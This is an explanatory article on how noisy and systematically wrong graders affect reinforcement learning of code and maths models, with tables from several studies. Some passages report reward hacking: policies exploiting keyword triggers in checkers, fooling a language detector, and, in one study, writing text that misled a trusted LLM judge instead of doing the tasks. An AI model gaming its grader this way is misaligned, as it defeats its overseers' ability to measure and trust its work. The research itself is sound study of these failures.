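A finer scale can reduce ties, but it also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate the same answers from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. In the table, "right" means the judge gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred. Each cell shows the figure for the 5-point scale first, then the figure for the 10-point scale.

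| Judge | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% → 61.2% | 7.4% → 11.7% | 42.5% → 27.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1% → 49.8% | 11.5% → 22.3% | 51.4% → 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% → 38.9% | 12.5% → 16.9% | 51.8% → 44.2% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% → 34.3% | 14.1% → 31.9% | 69.0% → 33.8% |

Llama gained more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. InternLM halved its ties, but right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so its new distinctions were no better than chance. A developer who checked only the number of ties would think the finer scale had helped InternLM most.

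The developer can get an even finer score by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of taking the single number that the judge writes. For the earlier judge with probabilities spread over 6, 7 and 8, this gives 6.65 from a single reading, with no random choice of score. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores based on a judge's probabilities matched or beat the ordinary 10-point scale for most judges, by up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. But these scores almost never tie, so under GRPO nearly every group would produce a full-strength update, including groups of equally good programs.

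Another approach is to treat small gaps between scores as ties. Rounding does this badly because it turns 7.4 and 7.6 into 7 and 8. Comparing the gap with the judge's noise works better and is easy to do when building preference pairs. Wong and colleagues filtered the training pairs for Meta's review tool by score gap, as described earlier.

Suppose run noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the developer keeps only pairs with scores at least 2 points apart.

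| True difference in quality | Pairs kept | Kept pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 50% | Nearly all |
| 4 | 96% | Nearly all |

Without the rule, 64% of the pairs with a true difference of 0.4 would be ordered correctly. The rule makes the pairs it keeps more trustworthy, but it discards half of the pairs that differ by two points.

In GRPO, the equivalent is to drop whole groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant, DAPO, that discards groups whose scores have a standard deviation of zero. This removes only exact ties, so a group with seven 7s and one 7.1 stays in and gets a full-strength update.

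A stricter rule would drop any group whose spread could easily come from noise. With run noise of 0.8, dropping groups with a standard deviation below 1.06 would remove about 95% of the groups in which all eight rollouts are equally good. The rule would keep 96% of groups in which true quality has a standard deviation of 2, but only about 18% of those in which it is 0.5, so the policy would get little help with finer improvements.

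To set either rule, the developer must first measure run noise by grading the same programs several times. Neither rule catches fixed errors. If a judge always adds three points for a comment reading "correct code", rollouts with the comment will score well above the others, and both rules will treat that gap as a real difference in quality.

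## What does random noise in the reward do to training?

Random errors, whose probability depends only on whether a program is correct, slow learning but don't reverse it, provided the grader accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones. The policy can still end up worse than one trained without noise, because training usually stops before it catches up and some training methods keep it close to its starting point.

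### Why the signal shrinks by J

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A wrong program gets an expected reward of 0.2 and a correct one gets 0.9. One formula covers both cases, with correctness equal to 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one:

expected reward = false positive rate + J × correctness

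For a wrong program this gives 0.2 + 0, and for a correct one 0.2 + 0.7.

GRPO then subtracts the group mean. If three of eight rollouts are correct, the expected mean is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.4625.

- A correct rollout scores 0.9 − 0.4625 = 0.4375 above the mean. With a perfect grader it would be 0.625 above, and 0.7 × 0.625 = 0.4375.
- A wrong rollout scores 0.2625 below the mean. With a perfect grader it would be 0.375 below, and 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.2625.

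The false positive rate cancels because it raises every rollout's expected reward by the same amount, leaving the perfect grader's signal multiplied by J. If J is 0, correct and wrong programs have the same expected reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. If J is negative, wrong programs receive more reward than correct ones on average.

These are averages, and single groups can differ a lot from them. If all eight rollouts are wrong, a perfect grader gives them all 0 and the policy doesn't change. The noisy grader accepts at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), which produces a full-strength update towards a wrong program. These errors cancel out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

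The reliability of a judge that gives numerical scores has a similar effect. Run noise that averages zero doesn't change a rollout's expected distance from the group mean, but it increases the standard deviation that this distance is divided by. In a large group, this multiplies the expected advantage by the square root of the within-group reliability. For the judge in the earlier example, whose within-group reliability is 0.2, the expected advantage is about 45% of what it would be without run noise.

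### What the division and clipping change

The factor of J is exact only for versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with the division, the average gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong rollout is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. That formula assumes a very large group. The next table gives the gap for groups of eight, with the same error rates of 0.2 and 0.1.

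| Chance that a rollout is correct | Gap with a perfect grader | Gap with the noisy grader | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.47 | 1.43 | 58% |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.30 | 70% |
| 95% | 2.47 | 1.57 | 63% |

Noise weakens the training signal most on hard tasks. With a perfect grader, a rare correct program stands out, and the division makes its advantage large. With the noisy grader, 81% of the accepted programs on the 5% task are wrong, so a pass is only weak evidence that a program is correct. In a very large group, only 36% of the signal would remain on that task.

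Clipping complicates the result further. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping stops those updates from moving a token's probability too far from its value when the policy generated the rollout. For example, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 might get no further push upwards once its probability passes 0.128, or downwards once it falls below 0.08.

Clipping has no effect at the first update because the policy hasn't changed yet. Rad and colleagues also find that it makes little difference if the steps are small. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that the simple scaling no longer holds once a token's probability leaves the allowed range. If the probability has risen above that range, to 0.14 for example, a positive advantage can't raise it any further, but a negative advantage caused by a grading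 error can still lower it. On average, the errors then pull the policy back towards its earlier behaviour.

Most developers use an optimizer called Adam to turn these signals into changes to the model's parameters. Adam rescales each update according to the size of recent ones, so a signal that is 30% weaker doesn't make the parameters move 30% less.

### Learning above zero, collapse below it

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight rollouts and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random, independently for each rollout. After two passes through the data, or 1,410 update steps, they measured how often the policy solved 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

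| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of J, as predicted. At J = 0.7, the policy gained 5.8 points, 73% of the 8.0 points it gained with perfect verdicts.

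The theory predicts the speed of change less accurately when J is negative. It predicts that a J of −0.1 will change the policy slowly, but the policy lost almost all its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have grown longer as the policy got worse. Their training software gave 0 to any answer over the length limit, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

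Their theory also predicts that noise affects how fast the policy learns, but that for any positive J the policy would eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped while the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what accuracy those runs would have reached.

### Why false positives cost more on hard tasks

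The two rows with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, or about eight problems. Training produced a better policy when the grader's only errors were rejecting correct programs than when its only errors were accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi use this result to argue that false positives generally harm training more than false negatives at the same J, but one pair of settings is weak evidence for such a general claim.

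Rad and colleagues connect the result to their finding that, late in training, the error rate falls faster if the grader makes no false negatives. But that favours the grader with only false positives, which did worse. The division by the standard deviation offers a better explanation. Here is the average gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong rollout for both graders, again in groups of eight:

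| Chance that a rollout is correct | Only false negatives | Only false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.73 |

When the success rate is 12.8%, as it is for the untrained model, the grader with only false negatives accepts few programs, all of them correct. For the grader with only false positives, 17% of accepted programs are correct. The gap is therefore 25% larger with false negatives, which is the same direction as the experimental result.

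When 80% of rollouts are correct, by contrast, the useful information comes from identifying the few wrong ones. A grader whose only errors are false positives never rejects a correct program, so every program it rejects is wrong.

If this explanation holds, random false positives do more harm than random false negatives on tasks the policy usually fails, and less harm on tasks it usually solves. Rad and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this reversal because their policies' success rates stayed far below 50% overall.

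### Flipping one rollout or the whole group

Graders with the same J can harm training by different amounts, depending on whether their errors affect rollouts separately or together. Plesner and colleagues tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems, used groups of 16 rollouts and rewarded the share of tests passed. An answer without a code block got −0.25, a penalty they never altered.

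The results for one group form a table with 16 rows for the rollouts and three columns for the tests. The researchers flipped passes and failures in four ways, each with a probability of 10%: each cell separately, whole rows, whole columns, or the entire table. J is 0.8 in all four cases. They then measured the policy on 90 other problems with the real tests. These are the highest scores during training:

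| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The entire table | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for every rollout | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All the results of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors that hit rollouts or individual results separately lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. The separate errors had only one or two training runs per setting, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, but both models show the same pattern.

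Flipping the entire table changes every reward r to 1 − r and the group mean m to 1 − m. A rollout's distance from the mean goes from r − m to m − r, so only its sign changes, and the standard deviation stays the same. In the earlier group with three passes out of eight, the advantages of +1.29 and −0.77 become −1.29 and +0.77.

If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

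The policy keeps 80% of the expected signal at 10% noise, 40% at 30% noise, and none at 50% noise. These figures hold only if every rollout has a test score, because the noise doesn't flip the −0.25 penalty for rollouts without one.

Separate flips produce the same expected rewards as whole-group flips, but only separate flips can give equally good rollouts different rewards. Suppose all 16 rollouts are correct, which is probably common once the policy scores around 0.9. Flipping the whole group turns every 1 into a 0, so the rewards stay tied and the policy doesn't change. If each rollout instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one is falsely rejected in 81% of such groups. When only one is rejected, it gets an advantage of almost −4, although it is as good as the others. When the researchers decided separately whether to flip each test result, more than 99% of these groups would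 have ended up with unequal rewards.

Plesner and colleagues point out that separate flips can change the ranking within a group, but they don't claim to have found the cause of the larger losses. A likely cause is that separate flips create false differences between equally good programs.

A noisy LLM judge usually grades each rollout in a separate call, so its run error resembles flipping each rollout's reward separately. A judge is unlikely to pass every wrong program in a group and fail every correct one. The losses of 3 to 5 points from separate flips at 10% noise are therefore a better guide to such a judge than the milder results from flipping whole groups.

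### How much whole-group noise did the policy tolerate?

Plesner and colleagues did most of their repeated runs in the mildest setting, where the entire table flips. They trained Qwen3 8B three to six times at each noise rate and averaged the scores from two fixed points late in training. Without noise, the average was 0.890.

| Chance of a flip | Expected signal kept | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
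|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 80% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 70% | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 60% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 50% | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 40% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 20% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The estimated losses stay below 1 point up to 20% noise and reach about 2 points at 30%, but the intervals extend to losses of nearly 3 points at 20% and more than 4 at 30%. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, not the uncertainty from choosing different problems. When the researchers compared peak scores instead, the intervals for the losses at 25% and 30% noise excluded zero.

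Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as evidence that whole-group flips of up to 15% do little harm, and as a source for the advice to prioritise precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. The current version is more cautious on both points. It sets no general tolerance threshold and says its experiment with unequal error rates can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse.

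For each group, that experiment randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a failure and, separately, whether to turn every failure into a pass. If exactly one change took effect, all the rewards were equal and the policy learned nothing from that group. If both did, every reward in the group was reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the chance of each outcome unchanged, so the design treats both kinds of error alike.

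Repeated visits to each problem probably help explain the tolerance. The training settings imply that the policy saw each problem about 33 times, and the researchers drew new noise each time. At 30% noise, fewer than 1% of problems would have had wrong rewards on most visits. At 40% noise, about 12% would have, which fits the sharp drop between those two rates. An error that persisted from one visit to the next would not average out this way.

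Noise also made the policy solve problems less reliably, though it could still find the solutions given enough attempts. With 40% noise, the share of single attempts that passed all three tests peaked at 0.756, compared with 0.814 without noise. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was 0.894 in both cases.

At 50% noise, scores late in training averaged 0.355 and varied widely between runs. Some runs rose above the untrained model's 0.487 for a while, even though the flipped test results carried no information on average. The noise did not affect the penalty for a missing code block, which could still teach the policy to format its answers properly, so part of the improvement at lower noise rates may also come from formatting.

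The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. These graders' errors may not be random. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader from the same family, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the grader kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were incorrect. The researchers did only one run with each grader, and each graded a different policy's programs, so this comparison isn't enough to determine which kind of error caused the gap.

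### How slower learning becomes a lower end point

The simplest reason is that the training budget is fixed. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a grader with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. By the same rule, their run with J = 0.7 would have needed about 2,000 steps to match the perfect-grader run at 1,410 steps.

Even that rule may be optimistic late in training. According to their equations, halving the remaining error takes about 1.4 times as many steps with a perfect grader, but twice as many if the grader makes any false negatives. Each further improvement therefore widens the gap between the noisy run and the noise-free one, and the noisy run may take a very long time to catch up.

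A penalty for leaving the starting model can lower the end point for good. Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The reward pulls the policy towards correct programs and the penalty pulls it back, and training settles where the two balance. Noise weakens the reward's pull but not the penalty's. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the balance point is then lower, however long training continues. Ignoring a small stabilising constant, their result is:

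final log-odds = starting log-odds + J / (β × standard deviation of the noisy rewards)

The log-odds of a success rate s is log(s / (1 − s)), and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model solves a task 20% of the time and β is 1. Training settles at a success rate of 68% with a perfect grader and 51% with a grader whose error rates are 0.2 and 0.1. If β is 0.1, the success rate gets close to 100% with either grader, so grader errors do almost no harm in this model when the penalty is weak.

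This doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues' claim about where training ends up, which applies without a penalty. With a penalty, their equations also give a lower end point. Their experiments and those of Plesner and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so neither measured its effect. El Mansouri and colleagues did train with a penalty, and the losses they report from noise differ greatly between models.

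The effect of noise also depends on the model, which J doesn't account for. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models on maths problems and flipped the rewards for every answer to some of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard maths benchmark when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing, as the theory predicts when J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

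Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that compares each answer's reward with a second trained model's prediction rather than with the rewards of a group of answers. That may have made the noise more harmful, but it can't explain why the Qwen model tolerated a higher noise rate under the same method.

The Llama model may have been close to instability even without noise. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 without any noise, then fell to 0.505 by the end of training. Its peaks under whole-group noise were similar, between 0.643 and 0.678, with one run at each noise rate. If a model tends to deteriorate even with correct rewards, moderate noise could be enough to ruin a run. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies used different tasks and training methods.

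Results from Qwen models may also understate the harm from noise. Some of these models improved at maths even when trained on random rewards, so an improvement under heavy noise doesn't prove that the policy learned from the rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### From short exercises to coding agents

The coding experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and programs short enough to write in one answer. Rad and colleagues ran each setting five times, but Plesner and colleagues based many of their comparisons on one or two runs. Most of the noise came from a random number generator, so those errors were unrelated to the code, whereas an LLM judge's errors may depend on the code it grades.

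Coding agents would probably tolerate less random noise than these policies did. Their tasks are harder, and on hard tasks even a modest false positive rate means most accepted programs are wrong. Their rollouts also take far more compute, so a developer may train on each task only once or twice instead of 33 times.

If whole-group noise is 20% and training visits each task twice, the rewards would be right both times for 64% of tasks. For another 32%, the rewards would be right on one visit and reversed on the other, so the two updates would roughly cancel. For the remaining 4%, both visits would push the policy towards the worse programs.

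## When do grading errors do more harm than random noise?

Random errors reward a particular wrong program only some of the time, so correct programs still earn more reward over many updates. A systematic error can reward the same wrong program every time, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever code the grader reliably rewards, correct or not.

Suppose a policy is learning to write `largest(xs)`, and the test suite uses only positive numbers. At the start, 20% of its programs are correct, 16% fail only on lists of negative numbers, and 64% have faults that the tests detect. The suite accepts 16 of every 80 wrong programs, so its false positive rate is 20% and J is 0.8.

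Correct programs and those that fail on negative numbers both earn a reward of 1, so training makes both more common. If they grow in proportion, the policy ends up writing 56% correct programs and 44% that fail on negative numbers. Every program then passes, so all programs in a group earn the same reward and learning stops. The false positive rate has risen to 100%, even though the tests are the same. If the errors had been random, a correct program would still have earned five times as much as a wrong one on average, and the policy would have kept improving.

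### What makes an error exploitable

A systematic false positive has a trigger, the property that makes the grader accept a wrong program. Gupta and Joshi call the error exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Programs with the trigger must also be rewarded often enough to compete with honest attempts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions by planting errors in an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers for 500 steps, with new questions at each step. Both models answered about 20% of questions correctly at the start. The table shows the share of test questions each model solved on a single attempt after training.

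| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
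| Accepts any answer with keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort these results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although "delay" understates OLMo's loss of 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Accepting near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, which left little to learn from.

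The two keywords had very different effects because they came with different habits. A policy can't produce correct answers at will, and at the start an ordinary attempt earned a reward only about one time in five. An answer with the keyword earned one every time, so training favoured whatever habits came with it. Keyword A came with normal step-by-step working, and the policy kept much of its skill, whereas keyword B came with a habit of making up the result.

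Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get under a perfect grader. In the earlier group, where three of the eight rollouts are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If two rollouts contain the trigger and one of them is correct, the conditional advantage is (1.29 − 0.77) / 2 = +0.26. If both are wrong, it is −0.77.

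They then trained about 60 more policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Outputs with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that correlated with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. A phrase that correlated with bad answers caused a collapse if it was common, but if it was rare, the policy usually stopped producing it before the error had much effect. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, and the one that appeared about twice as often caused a collapse.

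The effect on training also depended on how often the trigger earned a reward. When keyword B worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with the exact checker. This is probably because a correct answer always earns a reward, so a trigger that works half the time is the better choice only while ordinary attempts succeed less than half the time. On hard coding tasks, a policy might stay below that success rate for much longer than it did on these sums.

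The same error can also be exploitable for one policy and harmless for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced keyword B during training, so it learned as if the checker were exact.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed training. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, rather than both, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policies were worse after training, especially OLMo. They probably learned to guess consistently high or low.

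Systematic false negatives did less harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A code policy might similarly stop using a construct that its grader always wrongly rejects. But if the grader rejects everything in some area of programming, the policy cannot avoid the error and learns nothing there.

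The main results held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Still, the researchers chose the errors themselves, and arithmetic is much simpler than programming.

### A leaky test suite that did little measurable harm

Real test suites also have systematic false positives, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

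Zhang trained two sets of policies from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP exercises. Rewards for one set came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and rewards for the other came from a separate suite of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each suite. Zhang then used the larger suite to score both sets on 292 exercises they had not trained on.

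Policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but the extra reward came from inflated grades rather than greater skill. On the new exercises, these policies scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. That met the preregistered criterion, which required ruling out a loss of 1.5 points or more.

However, training on either suite improved the policies by only about 2 points on the new exercises. A loss of 0.74 points would be roughly a third of that gain, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss.

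The false positives did not grow either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the 400-step experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models, then ran 800-step experiments with both, which also showed no growth. The evidence from the longer runs is solid for DeepSeek but weak for Llama, where the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

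Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong programs. Many of the others failed because the larger suite rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or ran out of time, so even a suite with 105 tests per exercise can misgrade programs.

The policies seem to have kept making mistakes they made before training, rather than learning to exploit the tests. Zhang found the same wrong outputs in programs from the untrained models. For the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

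Two features of the setting may explain why Egashira and colleagues found so much more damage. First, a model could raise its reward on every question by learning to use the planted keyword, whereas a gap in an MBPP test suite rewards errors only on its own exercise. For example, mishandling negative numbers doesn't raise the reward on a task about dates. Second, when a group contains both correct programs and false positives, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones. The exception is a group in which every passing program is a false positive, which happened in about 12% of the Qwen groups with any passes.

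An LLM judge's weaknesses can be more like the keywords than the test gaps. For example, if a judge gives higher scores to code with a reassuring comment, adding one may raise the score on every task.

Zhang could also predict which exercises would produce more false positives. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per exercise, and Zhang recorded what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. Zhang estimated that repairing the 18 worst of the 250 suites would remove about half of the false positives. However, Zhang didn't train a policy with only those suites repaired, and some of the 18 rank high because of faults in the larger suite.

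### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Sometimes the grader works properly but compares the answer with a wrong reference. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies a particularly harmful case, in which the reference answers are mistakes the model tends to make.

Suppose three of eight rollouts give the model's most common wrong answer, two give the right one, and three give other wrong answers. If the reference answer is that common wrong answer, the three rollouts that match it get an advantage of +1.29. The two correct rollouts get −0.77, the same as the three other wrong ones. The error rewards a wrong answer and penalises the right one every time the question comes up in training.

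Earlier research had reported that training on entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only slightly. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind one such result and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 maths problems with wrong answers. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of maths benchmarks than the same model trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

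The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from an average loss of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward from wrong labels as from correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model's existing mistakes and the model explores fewer alternatives.

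Labels chosen at random did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This is surprising, because the model should rarely match a random number, and a group with no matches produces no update. GRPO may partly explain the harm, because a single lucky match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, which pushes the model strongly towards a meaningless answer.

Zhu and Kang also tested natural labelling errors on a coding task in which models turn questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples from a widely used dataset, then trained five large models on the original and corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one. This result matters more for code graders than the maths results, because people made these errors and the models had up to 685 billion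 parameters.

Gupta and Joshi classify the wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes as errors the policy cannot exploit. This is debatable, since the model often produced the rewarded mistakes and received more reward as a result. But each wrong label, like each gap in the MBPP tests, increases the reward on only one question, which may be why accuracy fell steadily with the noise rate instead of collapsing.

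### When the policy also misleads the stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. The tasks were general writing and instruction-following, not code. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the trusted judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and then used the small judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

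With judges that gave a score directly, the policies' rewards climbed, in most cases to the maximum, while the trusted judge's scores rose at first and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although the fall generally came later with larger judges.

With 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the trusted judge's scores rose too. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one Llama policy, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that misled the trusted judge into giving high marks. This still worked after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, which a different model, GPT-4.1, judged.

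The judges' agreement with the trusted judge before training did not predict any of this.

| Judge used in training | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Trusted judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Failed to stay high |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from the trusted judge | 0.86 | Failed to stay high |
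| 4B, reasoning learned from the trusted judge's examples | 0.86 | Rose to high levels, by deception in the outputs examined |

The last two judges had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results. One possible reason is that the 4B judge learned the trusted judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to mislead the small judge could also mislead the large one. A stronger model is therefore a risky oracle for a judge trained to imitate it. An oracle that runs the code would not share these weaknesses, but it couldn't assess maintainability.

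### Why a grader can become less accurate during training

A grader's false positive rate is an average over the wrong programs in a test set. Training changes which wrong programs the policy writes, so the rate on the policy's programs can change even if the grader doesn't.

Exploitation can raise the false positive rate, as in the `largest(xs)` example, but the rate can also rise when the policy improves, because a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones the judge tends to miss. Suppose a judge rejects every program that crashes and accepts half of those with a subtle logic error. If 80% of the wrong programs crash at first, the false positive rate is 10%. If the policy learns to avoid crashes until they make up only 10% of its wrong programs, the rate rises to 45%.

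Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison involved no training. They also cite a study on medical questions in which a weak judge graded a model during training. Among the rubric criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied, the share it got wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

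In the survey, this decline is a hypothesis for graders that compare answers with a trusted reference or test suite. Zhang's results are evidence against it for short exercises, because the share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed level. But the small models in that study may not have improved enough to change the kinds of mistakes they made.

### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

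In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi mainly conclude that an error's structure affects training more than its rate does. Random errors usually delay learning, while exploitable false positives can make training plateau or collapse even if they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit either gradually reduce accuracy or have limited effects. The rate still matters within each type, as Zhu and Kang's results show.

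This explains why some researchers found that training tolerates a noisy grader and others found noise destructive. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already favoured. Knowing that, for example, 10% of rewards are wrong isn't enough to predict the outcome without also knowing which outputs receive them.

Chance also plays a part in whether a policy finds an exploitable error. In one study the survey covers, 5 of 10 maths training runs against the same kind of judge collapsed. In another, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never exploited the other two. A short trial run that goes well is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

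The survey's conclusion rests on a narrow set of experiments. The training studies relied heavily on Qwen models, mostly used mathematical tasks, and rarely trained policies with more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results each come from one training run or one pairing of policy and judge. The survey's distinction between random and systematic errors also comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Because the studies differ so much, Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects rather than their size.

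They found no training studies on grading agents' work. Shum and colleagues' comparison of two reward models for coding agents comes close. Training collapsed with one of the models, but Shum and colleagues did not identify which errors caused the collapse.

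## What evidence would show that a reward is mostly noise?

When a code model stops improving, its developer may suspect that the grader's scores are mostly noise. This could mean either that noise makes up most of the variance in the reward or that the reward carries no information about which programs are better. The two claims need different evidence, because a reward whose variance is mostly noise can still train a policy.

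### Mostly noise or no information?

Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, and the grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 40% of programs. It accepts 60% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.2. The correlation between the verdict and correctness is also 0.2, so the reward explains only 4% (0.2²) of the variance in correctness.

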